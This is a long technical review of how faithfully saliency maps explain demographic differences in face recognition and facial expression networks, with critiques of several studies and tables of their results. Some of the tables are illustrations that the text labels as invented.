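Grad-CAM averages slopes, which suits many recognition networks badly. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that this averaging can also highlight places the network didn't use. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 at both the eye and the mouth, with slopes of 0.9 at the eye and −0.1 at the mouth. The average slope is 0.4, so Grad-CAM gives both places 1.6. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own slope, which gives 3.6 for the eye and −0.4 for the mouth, because the mouth counted slightly against the category. In Zhang and Günther's tests on ordinary object photographs, the two methods scored almost identically.

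### When maps are less accurate for one group

A method can pass all these tests on average and still work badly for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on tables of data about income, law students, hospital patients and defendants. They used LIME and other methods that imitate a complicated model with a simple one. Fidelity is how well the two models agree, for example the share of people for whom they give the same answer. The gap is the distance between the overall fidelity $F$ and the fidelity $F_j$ of the worst-served group:

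$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

The largest gap was 21.4 percentage points, when LIME explained a neural network that predicted whether law students from five racial groups would pass the bar exam. For hospital patients of different sexes, the gap was under one point. Training the original model to be fairer reduced most gaps but didn't remove them, and the worst-served group wasn't always the smallest one.

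These were not images, and fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, because a simple model can give the same answers as the model it explains for different reasons. Still, other studies had similar results. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found that such disparities are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear, as every face network is. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, 2025) found gender differences in faithfulness across five language models, even when the models were trained on particularly unbiased data.

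The closest test on faces is by Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*. Their networks detected whether a face shown to a camera was real or a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask. They made Grad-CAM maps, then either deleted the most important pixels or inserted them into a black image, and measured the networks' errors. A good map leads to high error after deletion and low error after insertion. The error values for women include a correction for the different error rates on unaltered images.

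| Trained on | Deletion, men | Deletion, women | Insertion, men | Insertion, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| Men only | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Women only | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.107 |

Huber and colleagues see clear signs of gender bias in the maps, with smaller gaps for the network trained on both women and men. The table supports a weaker conclusion. For that network, the maps score better for women on the deletion test but better for men on the insertion test. The same is true of the network trained only on women, and the two tests agree only for the network trained only on men. The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It leaves ethnicity and age to future work.

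When saliency maps are less faithful for one group of faces, the network can easily seem to focus differently on that group. *TrustSkin* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps for a network that recognises facial expressions were focused for light and medium skin tones but more diffuse or misaligned for dark ones. The network may use more scattered features on darker faces, or it may use the same features and Grad-CAM may locate them less well, for instance because the photographs have less contrast. A researcher could test this by repeating the darkening test for each skin tone. Darkening the areas that the diffuse maps highlight should hurt the network much more than darkening a random area if the maps are accurate, but should make little difference if they are not.

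### What theory rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can be useless for predicting how a network will react to a change. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for a baseline, such as a black image. It is *linear* if, whenever a network adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the value it would have on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features.

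With only one feature, such as the brightness of the mouth, completeness requires its attribution to be $f(x)-f(\text{baseline})$. The baseline can distort this result. If the score is 0.40 for a black mouth, rises to 0.80 as the mouth gets brighter, and falls back to 0.40 at the mouth's actual brightness, the attribution is zero, even though making the mouth slightly brighter would lower the score further. If the score instead rises to 0.80 early on and stays there, the attribution is 0.40, even though small changes to the actual mouth have no effect.

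Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for networks of realistic complexity, no rule for reading such values is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether the network is sensitive to a feature. This theorem concerns the worst case, but they also found failures on average in experiments with eight datasets. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for tiny changes, and it doesn't apply directly to Grad-CAM or occlusion. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network many times on altered inputs to find out.

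*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. For example, a person's two eyes carry much the same information, so a retrained network might be just as accurate but rely on the other eye. A ranking of the eyes must then either change or be wrong about one of the two networks. Treating both eyes as one region avoids the problem by giving up the order between them. Eyes and eyebrows, or wrinkles and grey hair, are harder to combine, so it is worth training several copies of the network to see whether the difference between groups appears in all of them.

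### What a failed check looks like

Suppose a researcher finds that a gender classifier's maps give the eyes a share of 0.31 in group A and 0.25 in group B, now with enough people for the difference to be statistically significant. The researcher then runs the checks separately for each group (all the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the eyes, trained network | 0.31 | 0.25 |
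| Share of the eyes, all weights randomised | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average Drop, highlighted area darkened | 42% | 21% |
| Average Drop, random area darkened | 12% | 17% |
| Maps that find a planted marker on the cheek | 94% | 61% |

The maps changed after randomisation, so the method passes the usual form of the test. But the difference between the groups only fell from 0.06 with the trained network to 0.05 with random weights, so most of it probably comes from the photographs or the shape of the faces.

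In group A, darkening the highlighted area lowers the network's score by 30 percentage points more than darkening a random one. In group B the difference is only 4 points, so those maps contain little information about what the network uses. The last row comes from a second network, which the researcher trained to rely on a marker that appears equally often in both groups. Before comparing the two figures in that row, the researcher has to confirm that adding the marker changes the network's output equally often in both groups. If it does, the network relies on the marker to a similar extent in each, and the maps fail to highlight it far more often in group B.

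So these maps can't support a claim about the eyes. The error gap is unaffected, because the researcher measured it without maps. The researcher could try again with small occlusion patches in several fill colours, but would need to repeat the checks for both groups, because a method that fails on one network may work on another.

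## Comparing networks trained on a single race or age group

Researchers can choose every photograph a network is trained on, a level of control they don't have over the faces a person has seen. In 2019, Nagpal and colleagues used this control to look for own-group bias, the tendency to better recognize faces from the group a person or network has been most exposed to. They trained one network on White faces and another on Black faces, then compared the networks' scores and saliency maps.

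### Own-group bias in people

*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) notes that psychologists have studied own-group bias for more than 50 years. Demonstrating it takes two groups of participants and two groups of faces. If White and Asian participants both recognise White faces better, the White photographs may be easier to tell apart. The evidence for own-group bias is a crossover, in which each group recognises faces of its own race better. Studies need the same crossover to show the bias in networks.

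The bias seems to depend heavily on which faces people have learned to tell apart. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) summarises studies of people of Asian descent adopted at a young age by European parents. These adoptees recognised White faces better than Asian ones, or both equally well. Adults usually have trouble recognising children's faces, but teachers who work with children don't. People improve only when they have to identify individuals, so just seeing many faces doesn't seem to be enough.

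In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) created a similar bias from scratch by controlling how people learned the faces of invented races. Training a network on one race is a more extreme version of the same idea.

### The 36 experiments

Nagpal and colleagues ran 24 experiments on race and 12 on age, each testing one network on one group. They used four recognition networks. LightCNN-9, the smallest, started from random weights. The other three were already trained on large collections of faces, LightCNN-29 on about 10 million images and ResNet-50 and SENet-50 on over 13 million. The researchers then fine-tuned these three by continuing the training on a smaller set of photographs of a single race.

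The White faces came from CMU Multi-PIE, a collection of studio photographs, and the Black faces from the MORPH mugshots. In each collection, 70% of the people were used for training and the rest for testing. The scores below are genuine acceptance rates (the share of same-person pairs the software accepts) at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

| LightCNN-9 trained on | White test faces | Black test faces |
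|---|---|---|
| White faces | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Black faces | 28.9% | 84.3% |

This is a clear crossover. On each test set, the network trained on the other race accepted about 50 percentage points fewer genuine pairs.

The two training sets differ in much more than race. Nagpal and colleagues used about 44,000 images of 336 people from Multi-PIE and 52,000 images of 10,409 people from MORPH. The White-trained network learned from about 235 of the Multi-PIE people, with some 130 photographs each, and the Black-trained network from about 7,300 of the MORPH people, with five each. The Multi-PIE photographs vary in lighting and expression, while the MORPH mugshots are much more uniform. Each network would probably have done better on its own collection even if everyone in both had been the same race.

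The racial groups may also be mixed. Nagpal and colleagues used about 10,000 more images from MORPH II than the number of Black faces Hiba and Keller counted in it, so their "Black" set may include White faces. They mention selecting frontal photographs from Multi-PIE, but not selecting by race.

The researchers also tested both networks on RFW, whose photographs come from the internet, to rule out an effect of the datasets. The Black-trained network performed about 22% worse than the White-trained network on RFW's White faces, compared with 64% (50 percentage points) worse on Multi-PIE. The gap shrank by more than half, whether the 22% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. This suggests that much of the original difference came from the photographs, but the gap may also have shrunk because both networks scored poorly on these harder images, which left less room for a difference.

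Nagpal and colleagues conclude from this check that own-race bias causes the drop in accuracy, but they give a figure only for White faces. The White-trained network had been trained on images with more varied lighting, so it might perform better on internet photographs of people of any race. Ruling this out would require showing that the Black-trained network does better than the White-trained one on RFW's Black faces.

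Nagpal's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Facial Analysis with Scarce and Biased Data* (2022), extends the study to 40 experiments and reports a similar drop in performance for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on one race. In the thesis, a LightCNN-9 trained on equal numbers of people and images from both races scored 85.1% on White faces and 61.6% on Black faces, which Nagpal takes as a sign of bias in the network.

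A simpler explanation is that balancing the groups at 236 people each cut the number of Black people from about 7,300 but hardly changed the number of White people. A network trained on far fewer Black people would be expected to do worse than the earlier score of 84.3%. The two test sets also still came from different collections, and pairs from MORPH may be harder because its photographs of one person can be years apart.

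### Eyes for one network, nose and chin for the other

Nagpal and colleagues made saliency maps with CAM and averaged them for each person the network had learned to identify. In the White-trained network, the averages were brightest around the eyes, with some brightness at the edge of the face. In the Black-trained network, they were brightest around the nose and chin. The maps from the ResNet-50 in the thesis differed in much the same way, highlighting the eyes for White faces and the chin and lips for Black faces.

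They link this to research on people, in which White participants mentioned eye colour, face shape and hair when describing White faces, and Black participants mentioned features such as the nose and lips when describing Black faces. The parallel is weak, because a witness may mention blue eyes simply because they are easy to put into words, even if face shape was more useful for recognising the person. According to *Independent Control of Race and Identity Information Reveals the Hidden Structure*, most studies of people also use faces in which race and identity vary together, so they can't show which facial properties produce the effect.

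The difference in photographs could explain the maps even if race played no role. In Multi-PIE, people change expression between photographs, which changes the shape of their mouths, so the eyes may be a more reliable guide to identity. In mugshots the expression is nearly constant, so the mouth and chin are more useful. A network trained on White mugshots might focus on the chin too.

The maps also never show the two networks on the same faces. Each average belongs to a person from the network's own training set, so the network, the race of the faces and the type of photograph all change at once. A better design would run both networks on both sets of faces and map the similarity between pairs of photographs, which works for people outside the training set. The table shows two possible results for the share of the map in the eye region (all the numbers are invented):

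| | If focus depends on training | If focus depends on the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| White-trained network, White faces | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| White-trained network, Black faces | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Black-trained network, White faces | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Black-trained network, Black faces | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Nagpal and colleagues' comparison covers the first and last rows, which are the same in both columns. Results for the middle rows would distinguish between the two explanations.

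A second set of pictures in the same paper shows a different pattern for the same networks. To make them, Nagpal and colleagues stretched the output of the final convolutional layer over the photograph, without weighting it by its effect on a score. They describe the network trained on White faces as using the whole face, with more focus on its boundary, and the network trained on Black faces as using the lips and the area above the eyes. A network trained on both races seemed to combine these regions.

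The unweighted pictures show where the layer is active, including activity that doesn't affect the network's output, so CAM is the better guide to what the network uses. But "eyes against nose and chin" is only one of two descriptions in the paper, and nobody checked either with the faithfulness tests. The paper also doesn't state whether LightCNN-9 averages its feature maps, as CAM requires.

Nagpal and colleagues compared the maps by eye. The thesis later added numbers by dividing each network's average map into eight patches, two across and four down, and calculating how red each patch was compared with its blue and green (red marks the highest values). Averaging the left and right patches gives these scores:

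| Patches | LightCNN-9, White-trained | LightCNN-9, Black-trained | ResNet-50, White-trained | ResNet-50, Black-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The patches appear to run from the forehead down to the jaw. For ResNet-50, the highest score is one row lower in the Black-trained network, which fits the description of the maps. For LightCNN-9, the network in the original study, the highest score is in the same row for both training groups. This doesn't confirm the difference Nagpal and colleagues saw in LightCNN-9's maps, but the patches are large and the measure is crude, so a real difference could be hidden within a row.

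### Networks trained on one age group

For age, Nagpal and colleagues trained three more LightCNN-9 networks, each on one age group, and again described their CAM maps:

| Training group | Regions highlighted in 2019 | Regions highlighted in the 2022 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 years | Hair and face shape | Hair, face shape and lips |
| 15–32 years | Lips, lower face and forehead | Mainly the eyes |
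| 33 and over | Mainly the eyes | Mainly the eyes |

In two accounts of what appears to be the same experiment, the middle group's focus region is the lips in the first and the eyes in the second. Either the maps changed when the researchers repeated the training, or the same maps fit both descriptions. In both cases, the difference between the two adult groups is unreliable. Only the children's maps differ from the others in both accounts.

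The photographs could also explain that. Most of the training images came from the Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset, which has over 160,000 photographs of people aged 14 to 62. For younger children, the researchers had only part of Adience, a collection of about 26,000 images of all ages. The child network learned from fewer photographs and a different source. Hair and clothing may also help to identify children in Adience if many photographs of a child come from the same day.

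These networks can't demonstrate own-age bias, because Nagpal and colleagues tested each one only on its own age group. There is no score for the child network on adults or for an adult network on children, so a crossover can't appear. The paper's evidence for the bias comes from the three pretrained networks instead:

| Network | 0–14 years | 15–32 years | 33 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Under 45% | About 81–83% | 77.9% |
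| SENet-50 | Under 45% | About 81–83% | 75.5% |
| LightCNN-29 | 30.5% | 54.5% | 66.0% |

All three did worst on children, and the error gap was large. The cause could be a shortage of children in the training data, or it could be that children look less distinct from one another and change faster between photographs. The same ambiguity exists in people. Guy and colleagues cite studies in which children, like adults, recognised adult faces better than children's faces.

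### A broad focus with a large gap

Nagpal and colleagues' own results are evidence against the idea that a narrow focus on the wrong region caused the errors, because a network that used the whole face for everyone still had a large accuracy gap. In the pretrained ResNet-50, the unweighted pictures covered a circle over nearly the entire face and looked similar for both races. Yet on RFW this network scored 90.6% on White faces and 77.3% on Black faces, so it rejected more than twice as many genuine pairs of Black faces as of White faces.

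The photographs also affect the size of the gap here. On Multi-PIE and MORPH, the same network scored 98.7% and 96.3%, a difference of only 2.4 points. Nagpal and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the amount and variety of the training data. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require a difference in focus.

The thesis nevertheless proposes a "bias index" that rates a network by the breadth of its focus. It uses the eight patch scores and counts a patch as important if its score is above 1:

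$$\text{Bias index} = S_{\text{ROI}} + (1 - S_{\text{Loc}})$$

$S_{\text{ROI}}$ is 2 if all eight patches are important, 1 if at least four are, and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{Loc}}$ is 0 if at least three neighbouring patches are important, and 1 otherwise. An index of 3 means "unbiased", 1 or 2 means "moderately biased", and 0 means "highly biased". The thesis suggests that developers could use the index to check a network before deployment without calculating any accuracies.

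Every network in the thesis's table that had specialised in one race gets 0, and all three pretrained networks get 2. The results for the pretrained networks show how little the index reveals about the size of an error gap:

| Pretrained network | Important patches | Bias index | White faces, RFW | Black faces, RFW | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 8 | 2 | 90.6% | 77.3% | 13.3 points |
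| SENet-50 | 4 of 8 | 2 | 90.4% | 76.4% | 14.0 points |
| LightCNN-29 | 7 of 8 | 2 | 82.1% | 58.2% | 23.9 points |

LightCNN-29 has the broadest focus of the three and by far the largest gap in error rates. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a broad focus doesn't guarantee similar error rates. The index comes from one average map per network, so it contains no comparison between groups. By these scores, ResNet-50 relied mainly on half the face, less than the description of its pictures suggests.

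### How fine-tuning narrows the focus

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison than training separate networks from scratch, because the maps before and after come from the same network. When Nagpal and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 and SENet-50 on White faces, the bright area of the maps shrank from most of the face to the eyes, while fine-tuning on Black faces shrank it to the nose and the centre of the face.

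The thesis measures this shift for SENet-50 with cosine similarity, where 1 means two maps have the same pattern. After fine-tuning on White faces, the network's map had a similarity of 0.897 to its original map and 0.946 to the map of the White-trained LightCNN-9. For Black faces, the figures were 0.948 and 0.971. In both cases, the fine-tuned map was closer to that of a small single-race network than to SENet-50's original map.

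These differences are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two unrelated networks would be. Cosine similarity tends to be high whenever all the values are positive and of similar size. For instance, the White-trained and Black-trained LightCNN-9 have a similarity of 0.99 when it is calculated from the eight patch scores, although Nagpal describes them as focusing on different regions. The thesis also doesn't give the similarity between the original SENet-50 and LightCNN-9, which would show how much closer fine-tuning brought them.

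Nagpal and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one group might make a network worse at recognising others. The concern is reasonable, but they report no scores for the fine-tuned networks on either race. Such scores would show whether the narrower focus came with more errors, but not whether it caused them, because fine-tuning adjusted all the network's weights, including those that determine how it uses the information from each region.

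### Own-group bias when the photographs match

Other researchers have produced own-group bias in networks without using mismatched datasets. As early as 2016, the model in *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* recognised Asian faces better after training on Asian faces and White faces better after training on White faces. However, its two training sets also came from different sources, so it did not avoid the mismatch.

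Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, took all their photographs from the VGGFace2 collection. They trained three copies of the same network, each on about 105,000 images. One copy was trained on 304 White people, one on 304 Asian people, and one on 152 people of each race. They then retrained the final layer of each copy to identify 200 new people, half White and half Asian, and tested the networks on other photographs of those people.

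The White-trained and Asian-trained networks each identified faces of their own training race better, while the network trained on both races showed no significant difference. Both own-race advantages appeared with three different training objectives. These results are much stronger evidence of own-group bias than the comparison between Multi-PIE and MORPH, because the photographs came from the same source and the number of people was equal.

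Tian and colleagues explain the bias by how spread out the faces of each race are in a network's "face space", rather than by focus regions. A recognition network represents each face as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in this space, where similar faces lie close together. In VGG-Face, which had learned from 1,984 White people, 211 Black people and 52 Asian people, the White faces were the most spread out. The network identified faces more accurately the further they were from the average face, with a correlation of 0.58.

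An invented example shows how a network can confuse people in one group more than in another, even when its saliency maps are identical for both. Suppose the network relies on the eyes for everyone, and one of its filters measures iris colour. For three people with blue, green and light brown eyes, the filter gives values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the network can tell them apart. For three people with dark brown eyes, it gives 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, so the network easily confuses them. The eyes are the focus region for both groups, but they provide less useful information for the second.

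VGG-Face had been trained on four times as many Black people as Asian people, yet the Asian faces were more spread out in face space, so spread doesn't depend only on the number of people in the training data. The correlation between spread and accuracy also doesn't prove that the spread caused the accuracy. But Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in people in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, which used recordings of brain activity from East Asian and White participants. When participants saw faces of another race, it was harder to tell from the recordings which face they were seeing, and those faces were packed more closely together in face space.

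*Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races in humans* reports that the differences between races in an identity-trained network were most evident in its fully connected layers. CAM saliency maps come from an earlier convolutional layer, so they could show the same focus region for two groups even if later layers separated the faces of one group much better.

Guy and colleagues tested how own-group bias grows with training. They trained 1,224 networks on White adults only, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of photographs per person from 1 to 300. Each network then had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, for White adults, Asian adults and infants aged four to six months. They measured performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-person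 pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The table shows how far AUC was below the figure for White adults:

| Training images | Asian adults | Infants |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10–99 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 100–999 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 | 0.191 |

With fewer than ten images, neither difference was statistically significant. Both grew with more training data of the same kind, mainly because the networks improved quickly on White adults and slowly on the other faces.

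The race result fits well with the crossover that Tian and colleagues found. The age result is less certain because no network in the study learned from infants. An untrained network does badly on every face, so if the infant test were simply harder, a gap would also appear only as the network learned. The infant photographs came from the researchers' own collection, and infants may look more alike than adults, either of which could make the test harder. Training a network on infants and testing it on both infants and adults would settle whether the gap comes from the training data.

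Mixing the groups during training seems to reduce the gap for race. Guy and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Akbari and Dobs trained networks on both White and Asian faces and found a much smaller own-group bias. Akbari and Dobs attribute the improvement to an integrated face space for the two groups, so their explanation doesn't depend on which part of the face the network uses.

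## Comparing racial and age groups within one network

A border gate or an online age check runs the same network on everyone who uses it. In 2019, Nagpal and colleagues compared a network trained only on White faces with one trained only on Black faces, which gives indirect evidence about how a single network treats different groups. A more direct method is to run one trained network on photographs of several groups and compare the saliency maps.

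This design uses the same weights for every face, so any difference between two groups' maps has to come from the images. The faces could differ in shape, skin or wrinkles, or the photographs could differ in lighting, pose, hairstyle or quality. But the design can't show how training produced the network's behaviour, because there is no second network to compare it with.

### Mean maps and variation maps for race

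In *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, Biying Fu and Naser Damer ran two publicly released networks, ArcFace r100 and the smaller, 50-layer r50, on RFW and BFW. They made a Score-CAM map for each photograph, using the final stage of convolutional layers. They also included a map of each photograph's mirror image, which evens out differences between the left and right sides of the face.

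For each racial group, they then calculated a mean map $\bar a$ and a variation map $\sigma$. If $a^k_{ij}$ is the value at pixel $(i,j)$ in the map of photograph $k$, and the group has $N$ photographs, then

$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a^k_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(a^k_{ij}-\bar a_{ij}\big)^2}$$

The mean maps looked almost the same for all four groups, in both networks and on both datasets. The error rates were far from equal, so Fu and Damer concluded that mean maps don't reflect the bias, and compared the variation maps instead. For two groups $g$ and $h$, the difference map is

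$$D_{ij} = \big|\sigma^{g}_{ij} - \sigma^{h}_{ij}\big|$$

As an invented example, suppose the maps of four faces in one group have the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 at the mouth, and those of four faces in another have 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Both means are 0.5, so the mean maps are identical there. The standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.32, so $D$ is 0.25. On average, the network relies on the mouth equally in both groups, but much less consistently in the second.

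Fu and Damer used White faces as the reference because both networks performed best on them. The variation maps for Black faces differed from those for White faces most around the mouth, chin and forehead. For Asian faces, the largest differences were at the cheeks and forehead, and for Indian faces at the nose and the outer corners of the eyes. Within each network, the difference map for each group had the same shape on RFW as on BFW, and the maps were largely similar across the two networks.

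Taking the absolute value hides which group's maps vary more, so Fu and Damer also summed each variation map along its rows and columns. Their description suggests that the maps of White faces varied more than those of the other groups, although the wording is ambiguous. If so, more variation went with fewer errors. But the maps also varied more in r50 than in r100, and Fu and Damer suggest that this could be related to the smaller network's lower accuracy. In that case, more variation went with more errors. It is therefore unclear whether more variation in the maps indicates higher or lower accuracy.

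### The support from facial measurements

Fu and Damer compare their results with a study of facial measurements. In that study, the arcs around the chin and below the nose were among the measurements that differed most between African American and White people. These arcs cross the chin and mouth regions, where the variation maps of Black and White faces also differed. The study had no data on Indian or Asian people, so it can support only one of the three comparisons.

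The facial measurements describe average differences in shape between groups, while a variation map shows how much the saliency maps differ within a group. If everyone in one group had a chin exactly 4 millimetres longer than everyone in the other, the average shapes would differ, but neither group would have any variation in chin length.

Even with a perfect match, a difference between the two groups' maps could have two explanations. The network may use the chin differently in each group, or the chin may sit in a different place after alignment and shift the map with it. Making the same maps from a network with random weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

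The variation maps for women and men differed most at the forehead and chin, two of the three areas that stood out for Black faces. Fu and Damer point out that people also rely on the chin and brow to judge gender. But hair, beards and head pose change how these areas look in many photographs, so they might stand out in almost any comparison between groups.

### How much of the difference is chance

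Fu and Damer don't test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. This matters because $D$ is an absolute value, so it is positive almost everywhere even if the groups don't really differ. If two random samples of $n$ faces come from the same population, and the map values at some point have a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average value of $D$ at that point is about

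$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

BFW has 5,000 photographs per racial group, which gives an average value of about 1.1% of $\sigma$. But these photographs show only 200 people, and maps of the same person tend to be alike. If all of a person's maps were identical, $n$ would be 200 and the average value would rise to 5.6% of $\sigma$. The real figure should lie between these values. A heatmap that stretches its colours from the lowest value to the highest would make even such small differences look like distinct focus regions.

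A researcher could repeatedly split the White group in half at random, keeping each person's photographs together, and compute $D$ between the halves to see how large it gets without a difference in race. The differences between racial groups would have to exceed this level, after adjusting for the smaller size of the halves.

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole result, since each group's pattern appeared on both datasets. Differences between the groups' photographs are harder to rule out. Neither dataset controls lighting, pose or image quality, so the photographs could differ between groups in the same way in both.

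The choice of reference group could also produce shared patterns. All three comparisons subtract the variation map of White faces, so anything unusual about the White photographs, such as more varied hairstyles over the forehead, would show up in all three difference maps. The forehead stands out in two of them. Comparing Black faces directly with Asian faces would show whether it still stands out without the White group.

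### Map differences and error rates don't line up neatly

Asian faces generally had the largest differences in variation. Fu and Damer think this is probably related to the networks' poor performance on this group. On BFW the explanation fits, because r100 had its highest false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) on Asian faces. These are the results for RFW, at the threshold labelled 0.001:

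| Error rate on RFW | White | Asian | Black | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR, r100 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| FMR, r50 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 10% | 9.0% |
| FNMR, r100 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| FNMR, r50 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

On this dataset, both networks falsely matched Black faces most often. In r50, Asian faces had the lowest FMR of the three groups compared with White faces, but the highest FNMR. Whether the largest map difference goes with the worst performance therefore depends on the dataset and the type of error. (The FMRs in the table are also far above the 0.1% that the threshold's label implies, so the comparison between groups is more useful than the exact values.)

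Another mismatch between the maps and the errors is that each of these maps comes from one photograph, while a false match involves two. Maps of the similarity between falsely matched pairs would reflect the errors more closely.

### The same region at a different level of detail

Saliency maps also leave out what kind of information the network takes from a region. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, studied this using spatial frequencies. Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes, such as the shading of a cheek, and high frequencies are fine details, such as eyelashes. The researchers removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from both photographs in a pair and measured how much the network's similarity score changed:

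$$h_b = \big|\,s(x,y) - s(x_b,y_b)\,\big|$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $x$ and $y$ are the original photographs, and $x_b$ and $y_b$ are the copies without band $b$. The results for each pair were rescaled to sum to 1 and then averaged for each racial group in RFW.

The researchers tested two existing networks and trained five more. One of the five was trained on about 1.2 million images of 28,000 people, with equal numbers from four racial groups. The other four were each trained on only three of the groups, which was meant to increase the bias. The frequencies that mattered differed between racial groups, and they differed more in the more biased networks.

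This may explain how a network could have nearly identical mean maps for two groups but different error rates. It could rely on the area around the eyes for everyone, but use fine detail there for one group and coarse shading for another. The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers ranked the groups for each frequency band, which puts one group first and another last even when the differences are negligible. If one group's photographs are blurrier or more compressed, their high frequencies will also contain less useful information, whatever the network has learned. Removing a whole racial group from the training data also removed a quarter of the images.

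The same paper describes an earlier study that made maps for pairs of faces and found that those of biased networks were spread over a wider area than those of a baseline network. Nagpal's "bias index", by contrast, treats a broad focus as a sign that a network is unbiased. The two approaches used different networks and methods, but together they suggest that the width of the highlighted area is a poor general measure of bias.

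### Expression recognition in children, adults and older people

*Bridging the gap in FER*, by Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, is the most informative study of this kind on age. The researchers trained three networks to recognise facial expressions: MobileNetV3, which is small and fast, and the much larger ConvNeXt-Base and Swin Transformer. A transformer divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The training set was AffectNet, with 257,168 images after cleaning. AffectNet has no age labels, so the researchers added them with an automatic age estimator, which has an average error of about five years on other datasets.

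The networks' test images were frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions. The photographs of children came from four datasets and those of adults from five. All the photographs of people aged 60 and over came from one dataset, FACES, which has 114 images of them for each expression except "surprise", for which it has none. Part of the difference between the older people and the other groups could therefore come from how FACES was made. FACES also contains younger adults, so comparing the age groups within that dataset would have avoided the problem.

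To make the heatmaps, the researchers calculated a gradient-based saliency map for each photograph, transferred the maps to a common face shape, and averaged them for each expression and age group. They trained each network five times on different parts of the data and included all five versions in the averages, so a pattern is less likely to come from a single unusual training run.

The averages changed little with age overall, but in ConvNeXt the nose mattered less for "disgust" in older people, and the forehead and the area between the eyebrows became steadily less important with age for "sadness" and "neutral". The highlighted regions also differed between networks. For "anger" in adults, for example, MobileNetV3 highlighted the eyes instead of the brow.

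The largest error gap was for "neutral". All three networks often labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and folds cause these errors, because the maps for all three expressions highlight the forehead, eyes and corners of the mouth. The network may be using forehead lines to detect a frown at any age, and so mistake an older person's wrinkles for one. This could happen even if it focused on the same regions in every age group.

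### What happened to the maps when the gap shrank

The researchers then tried to reduce the gap. In their most successful method, each training image counted more if its combination of expression and age group was rare. The weight for expression $s$ and age group $a$ was

$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of training images with that combination and $N_{\min}$ is the number for the rarest one. If the rarest combination had 100 images and happy adults had 50,000, each image of a happy adult would count only 1/500 as much as one from the rarest combination.

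The table shows F1 scores averaged over all expressions except "surprise". For sadness, for example, F1 combines the share of faces labeled "sad" that are sad with the share of sad faces that the network labels correctly. A perfect score is 1.

| Network | Training | Children | Adults | 60 and over | Gap between adults and 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Standard | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.753 | 0.092 |
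| ConvNeXt | Weighted | 0.770 | 0.852 | 0.814 | 0.038 |
| Swin | Standard | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.754 | 0.073 |
| Swin | Weighted | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.037 |
| MobileNetV3 | Standard | 0.778 | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.098 |
| MobileNetV3 | Weighted | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.042 |

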